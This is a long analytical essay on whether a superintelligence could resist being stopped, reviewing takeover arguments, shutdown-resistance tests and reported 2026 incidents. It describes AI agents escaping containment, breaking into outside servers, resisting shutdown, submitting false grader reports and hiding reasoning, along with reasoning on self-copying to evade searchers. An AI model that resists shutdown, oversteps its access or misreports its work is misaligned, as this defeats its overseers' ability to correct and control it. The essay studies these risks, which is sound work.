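The second premise mostly follows from the definition of superintelligence. A superintelligence would be better than any human at predicting its operators and finding holes in their security. It could behave well until resistance was likely to work. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only to serve its goal would stop cooperating as soon as cooperation no longer served that goal. Good behaviour in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how a system would act with more power.

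*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, points out that a system could also protect itself by spreading copies of itself. If it hides one copy in each of ten places, and searchers have a 90% chance of finding each copy, they have only a 35% chance of finding all ten. With fifty copies, the chance falls to about 0.5%. These figures assume that each search succeeds or fails independently, but a method that finds one copy might find them all. Each copy also needs powerful chips, whose owners may notice that somebody is using them.

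Seeing an attack coming is not enough to defeat it, though. A perfect chess player with only a king still loses to a competent opponent with a king and a queen. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a similar point with a simulation. He separates intelligence from knowledge and from control, by which he means the actions that a system can actually carry out. In the simulation, an agent makes discoveries by testing ideas. A cleverer agent picks better ideas, but each test takes just as long:

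chance of picking a useful idea = β + (1 − β) × r

Here β is the agent's intelligence, from 0 to 1, and r is the share of available ideas that are useful. In one comparison, Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligence a β of 0.9. If one idea in ten is useful, the ordinary agent picks a useful one 19% of the time and the superintelligence 91% of the time. If a new technology needs 20 discoveries, one after another, and each test takes a month, the superintelligence needs about 22 months and the ordinary agent nearly nine years. If each test takes a second, the superintelligence needs about 22 seconds.

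This superintelligence can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare useful ideas are, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1. The limit depends on the numbers Luuk chose and rises to 1,000 times in his most extreme comparison. A real superintelligence might also run many tests at once or design more informative ones. The simulation is therefore better at showing why physical experiments would slow a superintelligence down than at showing by how much.

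Luuk accepts that this protection is weak when all the work is digital, or when a dangerous machine already exists and only an approval procedure guards it. Compulsory approvals can help even then. In his digital simulation, they cut the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because both wait equally long for permission.

### Chips, power and human workers

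*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues against the third premise. To dominate the world, a superintelligence would need computers, electricity, raw materials, factories and people to maintain them. It would also need permits and lawyers, because it could not defy governments until it had built military power. This could take years, and people could turn off the power stations for as long as they ran them.

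In the comments, a reader answered with a scenario from Yudkowsky. An AI works out how proteins fold, then emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory that makes the protein and posts it back. The proteins assemble into a machine that builds a better machine, and a few days later the AI has microscopic factories. The essay's author replied that a parcel contains very little material, and that large-scale production would need large laboratories. The reader responded that machines that doubled in number every 100 seconds would soon solve that problem. At that rate, a milligram of machines would become about 69 tonnes in an hour, given enough material and energy.

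Nobody has shown that microscopic factories that copy themselves are possible, and even the fastest-growing bacteria take about ten minutes to double in number. AI can now predict the shapes of most proteins. This has not led to microscopic factories, although designing a working machine is much harder than predicting a protein's shape.

A superintelligence could use what people have already built, so it might not need exotic machines. It could earn money online, rent chips and hire people who didn't know who their employer was. People might also give it control willingly. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes AI taking up a growing share of the economy, which gives people even more reason to hand control to it.

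A superintelligence might be impossible to stop even if it didn't dominate the world. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) introduces the idea of a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe but not to take total control. For example, people might not dare switch off a system that could release a deadly virus, even though it still relied on their power stations. Each side could then destroy the other, so people would keep some bargaining power.

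### What a three-month lead is worth

The fourth premise is that nobody else is strong enough to resist. Bostrom argued that after a fast takeoff, a single project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals rather than on a fixed level of ability. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

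Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and research speeds up tenfold for each company once its AI reaches a certain level. By the time the second company reaches that level, the leader has made as much further progress as would normally take thirty months. The gap in progress is now ten times as large, even though the second company is still only three months behind by the calendar.

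| Lead by the calendar | Gap at the normal pace | Gap at 10 times the pace | Gap at 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 3 months | 3 months | 30 months | 25 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |

At the rate METR measured from 2019 to 2025, AI agents can complete tasks about 35% longer after three months of progress and about 20 times as long after thirty months. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, assuming that r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and that nothing else slows progress.

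It is harder to say whether such a gap would be decisive. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, looked for an answer in military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after navies introduced iron-hulled steamships. He concluded that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years would be equivalent to those 30 years. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

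Kokotajlo writes that a six-month lead would then be worth 15 to 150 years, but his multipliers give 5 to 50. A six-month lead would be worth 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. A decisive lead is therefore plausible near the top of his range but not at the bottom.

Nuclear weapons make dominance harder, because a country far behind in AI could still destroy its rival's cities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or help build an impenetrable missile defence. Analysts disagree about how likely this is, and such a defence would require building a huge number of interceptors. A rival that saw an intelligence explosion under way might also attack before it was too late. The paper gives reasons to doubt that states would do this, but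 notes that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

A superintelligence might also be impossible to stop because the people who control it have used it to take power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list this as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI itself. The people in control could still switch the AI off, but nobody else could make them do it.

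### When rivals can catch up

A lead lasts only if rivals can't copy the leader's work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that catching up is easier than pushing ahead, because a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs. It could also steal the leader's model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) measures a lead by how many months the leader could stop work and still be ahead. If a follower is six months behind but can move at twice the leader's usual pace by using the leader's ideas, the leader can stop for only three months.

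Faster progress makes copying less effective. Suppose spies steal the leader's newest model every month. At the normal pace of progress, their employer is never more than a month behind. If the leader speeds up a hundredfold, the stolen model may fall eight years' worth of normal progress behind before the next theft. Kokotajlo doubts that spying would speed up nearly as much as research. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its first bomb.

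Thieves also need enough chips to run what they steal, and people or AI systems able to improve it. A leader can make copying harder by using its best models only internally, so that rivals can't train on their outputs. An advantage in factories is harder to steal than one in software, but it takes much longer to build and is easier to see.

### One superintelligence or many

Several companies with similar systems might keep one another in check. Kokotajlo replies that a leader doesn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everyone's published ideas as well as its own secrets. Suppose ten projects each keep half of their discoveries secret and publish the rest. If the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and the other nine make 10 each, the leader can use 57 of the year's discoveries and each rival can use 56.

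The leader is only slightly ahead, and its lead becomes large only if discoveries make further discoveries easier. If the nine rivals share their secrets, together they have 96 discoveries to the leader's 57. Kokotajlo thought that such a coalition would be difficult because AI research depends on talented people talking face to face. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2019, because AI agents do much of the work and laboratories could send each other models and code as files.

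A balance between AI systems would not necessarily protect people. Before 1914, European powers kept one another from dominating the world but divided most of Africa among themselves. Superintelligences might likewise compete with each other while agreeing that people should not be able to switch them off. Copies of a single model might cooperate easily because they have the same goals. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately but coordinated through a makeshift message board.

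Rivalry between AI systems could still help people if some are loyal to them. It could also make a system more cautious about seizing power. Bostrom admits that other powerful agents complicate his argument about instrumental goals in ways nobody fully understands.

### Thorstad's case against the growth premise

Bostrom's argument for a decisive advantage relies on a fast takeoff. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach human level, but denies that there is good evidence for the growth that is supposed to follow. He raises the usual problems of scarce ideas and bottlenecks, and also examines how Bostrom reached his conclusion.

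In one of Bostrom's models, AI gets easier to improve as it gets smarter. Bostrom bases this on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. He treats the research effort behind these doublings as roughly constant. Thorstad cites economists who found that maintaining this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Chips had therefore become harder to improve, the opposite of what Bostrom assumes for AI.

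Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing brings only linear growth in intelligence. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, programs' ratings rose only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

The chess example is less reassuring than it looks, because each equal gain in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about 10 to 1, and another 400 points raises them to 100 to 1. If conflicts between AI and people work anything like chess, linear progress could be enough for the AI to win almost every time.

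Thorstad also argues against a more extreme claim than the four premises require, that growth will continue until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. His paper is a strong answer to anyone who expects that result, but a weaker answer to models in which AI compresses a few years of progress into one. That compression could still turn a short lead into a large one.

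Some arguments that AI could take over don't rely on explosive growth. Thorstad thinks these arguments have to explain how a system could dominate when rivals have time to compete and people have time to react. They also have to show that ordinary abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, would be enough.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument that doesn't require any AI to seize power. It starts from the fact that economies and governments mostly serve people because they need people. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments rely on workers to pay taxes, and on police and soldiers who can refuse orders.

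If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies and governments depend less on people. A company that insists on human supervision loses business to one that doesn't. Workers lose wages and the power to strike. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, as already happens in some countries where the government relies on oil revenue. If it also uses AI for policing and defence, it no longer has to worry that police and soldiers will disobey.

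Attempts to fix one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Stopping remains technically possible for most of this process, but the losses from stopping grow. A country that switched off its AI systems early on would lose some convenience and profits. Once those systems ran its hospitals, payments, food deliveries and defences, switching them off would cause immediate harm, and countries that kept theirs would pull ahead. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that this kind of loss of control has no single agent behind it and no single defining event. People might therefore never have a clear moment to act.

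This argument replaces or drops most of the original premises:

| Premise | Takeover by one AI | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that shutdown would frustrate | Needed | Not needed, as each AI may do exactly what its users ask |
| Ability to foresee and prevent shutdown | Needed | Not needed |
| Resources | The AI has to acquire them | People hand them over |
| Nobody strong enough to resist | Rivals and governments are too weak | Those who could resist find it too costly, and may later lose the power to do so |

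The argument has gaps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stopped improving before it could replace most workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power. Oil money also doesn't always ruin a democracy. Norway has remained democratic, although it already was when it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens. Voters could also protect their position by law while they still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. They show convincingly that this pressure would exist, but not that every country would give in to it or that the result would be permanent.

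### Which premises need a fast takeoff

The first premise doesn't depend on speed. A system that took forty years to build could have the same reasons to avoid shutdown as one that took forty days. The second premise depends on how capable the system is, not on how quickly it became capable. A slow takeoff helps people prepare, because they can practise on weaker systems and learn how those systems get around controls. This practice is less useful if stronger systems find methods that weaker ones never tried.

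A fast takeoff makes the third premise harder to satisfy. A superintelligence that appeared next week would have few capable robots and would depend on people to run its power stations. One that appeared after twenty years of gradual progress might find AI already controlling automated factories and power grids. A fast takeoff would help a superintelligence mainly if it could do enough damage through computers alone, or design a weapon that needed very little equipment.

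The fourth premise depends most on speed if one system has to defeat everyone else. At the normal pace, a three-month lead is too small for that, and rivals have time to copy the leader or combine against it. At ten times the pace, the same lead might be enough in some areas, such as attacks on computer networks, and at a hundred times the pace it could be enough in many more. If many AI systems gain power together, or people keep handing control to them, the fourth premise could become true without a fast takeoff.

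## What incidents, tests and emergency studies show about stopping an AI

Companies already have to stop AI agents that do things nobody authorised. None of these agents is a superintelligence, but these cases are the only direct evidence of how people stop an AI and what gets in their way. It helps to ask separately whether people can stop one running copy, whether they can stop every copy, and whether anyone notices in time, because a company could easily manage one of these and fail at another.

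### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case began inside OpenAI in spring 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access but got around both restrictions. They left messages for each other on an internal service. In July, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

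| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the internal service, and security staff opened an investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but the agents set up a new message board |
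| 11 July | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had found an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and said so publicly |

OpenAI started stopping the agents eight days after they got into Hugging Face's servers, and 68 days after the first message. One team had seen part of the problem in May, but the people in charge of the July response didn't know how important that finding was. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. The company found that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, although an incident is easier to catch after people have studied it.

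Once OpenAI acted, it could end the test runs. It also quarantined the parameters of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI mentions no agent trying to prevent either step in its account. According to OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), a summary of news reports from July, no agents left OpenAI's network. The agents had reached other companies' computers, but the model itself was still running on machines that OpenAI could switch off.

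The agents kept looking for a way to pass the test, but there is little sign that they were trying to survive. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing. In later tests, the same model was over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

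However, on the day OpenAI began to stop them, the agents had also gained full administrator access to a computer cluster that supported its test environments. Such access could have been very useful to a system trying to stay switched on.

### Other cases OpenAI has published

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. It learned of three of the four June cases in its latest batch only in August or September, too late to interrupt them.

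| Case | Who noticed, and when | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| In June, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked it | OpenAI, which published the case in October | The model got the data |
| On 26 June, a model found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something in a test | OpenAI, in September | The payment went through |
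| On 6 October, a model used to grade other models tried to submit false reports of its findings | OpenAI, within ten days | OpenAI published the case |

An Australian Medicare portal was also breached in June. On 18 June, a research model looking into the cost of public healthcare entered restricted parts of a statistics service. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the responsible agency, on 10 September, 84 days later, when the government could no longer stop anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay on 24 September, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). Emails and texts later published in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) showed delays in Canberra too.

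The damage seems to have been small. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the model reached anyone's personal records. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that the portal also gives the public anonymous access to statistics. Albanese said the model had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking.

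Outsiders exposed at least one case before OpenAI did. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents used the site as a message board and that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. Gizmodo names Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen as outside researchers behind the report that made the case public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Later in September, OpenAI published six cases under a new disclosure framework.

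We can't estimate how often agents misbehave from the 19 cases, because they include only what OpenAI found and chose to describe. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Other companies may have had similar incidents without finding or reporting them.

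### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let people shut them down. Thorstad (2026) describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Palisade gave thirteen models maths problems, which they had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would start a program to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and answered more questions.

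Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown mattered more. When Palisade told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when Palisade told it to comply even if it hadn't finished its task. The rate fell to 2% only when Palisade told the model that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

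Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They ran a similar test on three leading models, with instructions that gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. None of the models resisted, even when told that a newer system would replace them, which should have provoked any survival instinct.

A small replication supports both sets of results. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated Palisade's test on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs even though its instructions told it to allow shutdown. Palisade had found 23.4% with a larger sample. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, the model never resisted in 100 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

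The reply is a good argument that these models have no survival instinct, but it is a weaker answer to Bostrom, who argued that a machine could resist shutdown merely because it had a task to finish. Palisade's models did roughly that. DeepMind's finding is useful because it shows that clear instructions could override the task. But operators must foresee the conflict to write such instructions, and the BlueDot participant notes that resistance might return under greater pressure.

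### Newer models and more realistic requests

Thorstad also objects that Palisade used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test that covers many more situations. The researchers inserted a request to stop into records of agents at work and looked at what a model did next. They used seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six kinds of request and ten insertion points in each record, for 63,000 tests in total. The requests ranged from a plain order to stop to a notice that the task had been cancelled.

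The models could also check whether a request really came from the operator. With this check available, they failed to stop in 0.8% of software repair tests, 3.6% of tasks done by typing commands, and 1.4% of real conversations with software developers.

Before adding the check, they had run a smaller set of tests without it. In another experiment, also without the check, they hid fake requests to stop in files that the agents had to read. The results for tasks done by typing commands were:

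| Model | Failed to stop, with a check | Failed to stop, without a check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

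Strangers can easily disrupt an agent that stops whenever any text tells it to, while a suspicious agent may ignore its owner. Fable 5 almost never obeyed a fake stop request, but without a way to verify requests, it also ignored nearly a quarter of the real ones. With a way to verify them, it obeyed all the real ones in this set. Much of the problem is therefore ordinary engineering, because developers can give agents a reliable way to recognise their operators.

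In the conversations with developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was real. Models mostly gave reasons to do with their work, such as being nearly finished, or said that the request looked suspicious. When one request warned Kimi K3 that the budget was running out and told it to stop, the model wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix". Biyani and colleagues caution that these explanations may not be the models' real motives.

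Grok 4.6 did far better here than Grok 4 did in Palisade's test. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but more capable models clearly don't always resist more. In Biyani and colleagues' main tests, Qwen 3.8 27B had the worst results, though it is far from the most capable of the seven models.

### Asking an AI to stop and making it stop

These tests measure how often a model cooperates. An operator may not need its cooperation, because a model can act only through the program that runs it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how the law could deal with AI agents, makes this point and describes an instruction as one more thing for the model to weigh. If a company asked 1,200 agents to stop and 1.4% ignored the request, about 17 would carry on, whereas ending the programs that run them would stop all 1,200.

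An operator can nearly always stop one copy of a current model, provided that the operator controls the machine and the agent can't interfere with the off switch. Palisade's models could interfere because the shutdown program was on the computer they were using. It is safer to put the switch where the agent can't reach it. The Hugging Face incident shows that this takes care, since OpenAI had thought that its test environments were sealed.

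### Stopping every copy

OpenAI could stop its agents because they were running on its own computers. It would have had much more trouble stopping them if someone had copied the model's parameters and run it elsewhere. Developers of models that anyone can download, such as Qwen and Kimi, already have this problem. They can stop offering a model, but they can't switch off other people's copies.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, considers an extreme version of this problem. He assumes that an AI has spread or is likely to spread around the world, and that it threatens the survival of the US government and the well-being of humanity. He then looks at three things the United States might do by itself at short notice:

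| Option | What it would require | Damage | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | About 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse | Widespread loss of power and communications, and perhaps nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield computers, and nobody can test the real effect in advance |
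| Shutting down the internet | Control over many network operators in different countries, or disconnecting major exchanges and undersea cables | Severe disruption to finance, industry, public safety and the armed forces | Traffic can take other routes, including satellites and private cables |
| Releasing specialised AI to hunt down the rogue system | Tools whose effectiveness is still speculative | The new AI might get out of control too | A sophisticated opponent might defeat it |

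An electromagnetic pulse would help only if it harmed the AI more than the people fighting it. Vermeer points out that an AI with shielded robots or backups might recover, while people would have lost the computers and power supplies they needed to respond. Covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 nuclear explosions. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back.

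The internet has few central points that anyone could switch off. For example, twelve organisations run the main servers that match website names to numerical addresses, and nine of them are based in the United States. Even if all of these servers went down, most lookups would work for about another day because other computers keep copies of the addresses. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of undersea cables might interrupt most traffic. This would make it harder for copies of an AI to spread or coordinate, but each copy could keep running where it was.

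Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that countries should prepare together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. His paper deliberately leaves out more limited measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better if people knew where the AI was. It also leaves out joint action by many governments. The AI in his scenario can keep itself running without human maintainers, which no current system can do. So the paper gives good reasons not to count on a last-minute rescue by one country, but it doesn't show that a widespread AI would be unstoppable.

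### Noticing in time

Delays in noticing problems were the clearest weakness in OpenAI's cases. Somani, Friedman and colleagues had already warned about this in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). They found no agreement on which signs best warn that people are losing control of an AI, and no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Governments depended mostly on developers to test and monitor their own models. These problems turned up in 2026, when an early sign didn't reach the right people and a government had to wait for a company to tell it about a breach.

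The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries, also treats loss of control as a continuing risk. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report describes autonomous systems as especially risky because people can less easily step in and limit the damage. It also found that AI had become better at working autonomously.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Automated monitors now alert researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is much shorter than eight days, but agents can do a lot in half an hour. During the July incident, one agent gave another a six-minute deadline. OpenAI therefore wants to build systems that stop the most serious cases automatically.

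Using AI to watch other AI has its own problems. The model that tried to submit false reports in October was one of OpenAI's graders. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down. *The Law of Stop* describes exercises in which models also got past human oversight, partly because the evaluators had become inattentive and too trusting.

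Even after noticing an attack, people have to work out what is behind it, because switching off a company's data centre would do little good if the attack came from somewhere else. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible, because the answer would shape how other countries responded.

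### From current models to a superintelligence

The shutdown tests are weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, whether they find low or high rates of resistance. A low rate might only mean that the system had recognised the test and was waiting for a better opportunity. *The Law of Stop* notes that current models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how often they resist in real use. Biyani and colleagues found that tests based on real conversations were harder to recognise, which helps for now, but a much more capable system might still recognise them. A high rate may not predict a superintelligence's behaviour either, since many of today's failures come from confusion that a more capable model might avoid.

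Evidence about stopping a system by force also has limits. OpenAI's control of its computers would matter just as much with a superintelligence, but only while the system stayed on those computers and OpenAI still controlled the switch. The agents in July found ways past restrictions that OpenAI had tested. A more capable system would probably find more ways past them and could hide its activity better.

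The evidence about people and institutions applies more readily to more capable AI, because slow reporting and unclear responsibilities don't depend on how capable the AI is. These problems would do more harm during a fast takeoff. If AI were advancing at ten times its normal pace, a government that learned of an incident after 84 days would have missed the equivalent of more than two years of normal progress.

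## How developers' decisions shape the path

OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests in 2026 without the software that checks a model's reasoning, which probably gave its agents more time to break into Hugging Face. A takeoff would depend on many such decisions. Until AI can run a whole laboratory by itself, someone has to give it chips, accept its work, pay for the next training run and decide who may use the result.

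### Who decides what

| Decision | Who makes it | Why it matters for a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips to give to AI that does research | Executives and research managers | More chips run more AI researchers, but leave fewer for customers and experiments |
| How much of the AI's research people check | Research managers and safety staff | Less checking speeds up each round and makes faults harder to find |
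| Whether to train a more capable model | Executives and the board | Without new models, only the existing ones can do the research |
| Whether to release the model | Executives, sometimes after talks with the government | Outsiders find out what it can do, and rivals can learn from it |

The companies have said openly what they want the chips for. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects an autonomous AI "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) puts the chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, though he calls this a reluctant view. Both men's companies are paying for the work they predict, so their forecasts are partly statements of intent.

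Human review is shrinking, though perhaps nobody decided that it should. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Each team can hand over a task when the AI seems good enough at it, and hundreds of these choices together have the same effect as a policy. Chan and colleagues warn that people who stop doing the research lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems.

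Decisions about training and release are easier to see. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by early September, OpenAI was ready to release Astra widely, but would at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Later that month, Stan wrote in *The window for action may close* (2026) that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models.

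Companies sometimes stop without waiting for their rivals. But each company decided for itself what was safe enough, and the Astra delay lasted only weeks.

Companies also hold back models for reasons that have little to do with danger. According to *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was very expensive to run and that it wanted to make the model more efficient before any general release. Governments have some influence on releases too. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 investors and executives complained to Axios that Washington was making these decisions case by case, and that they wanted clear rules.

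### Why progress can look sudden from outside

An unannounced superintelligence would surprise the public but not the people building it. Suppose a company improves its models steadily and releases one every six months. Outsiders see a jump with each release that staff don't see. If AI then speeds up the research, the jumps get bigger.

Something like this already happens on a smaller scale. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it said was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and producing data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and said it routinely trains experimental versions that it never means to sell. Outsiders learned how good another unreleased Claude model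 was at mathematics only when it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

In November, Mills (2026) described a wider gap in *Scoop*. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and in internal tests the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

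The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests that developers reward them for passing, sometimes by getting around safety measures. The most advanced internal models sometimes hide their written reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the main training run of a recent model to improve security.

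The Axios report relies on anonymous sources, and "many employees" could mean dozens or thousands. Employees who want their company to stop also have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. But in the replies Axios quotes, neither company denies having much stronger models or having trouble controlling them. Axios also says these models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field, so they are not superintelligent.

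Employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse by criminals, but it would do little to prevent a takeoff, because the model would still be working on its successor. Anthropic similarly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use would also widen the gap between what the companies know and what everybody else does, making a surprise more likely.

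### The vote in *AI 2027*

The plot of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, depends on whether a fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps using its model Agent-4 internally. OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Its copies do better at some safety research when staff add random noise to them, as if they had been sabotaging the work. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, but after somebody leaks a memo about it to the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide what to do.

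The worried researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that an AI nobody can trust is doing the work. Their opponents say the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

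| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
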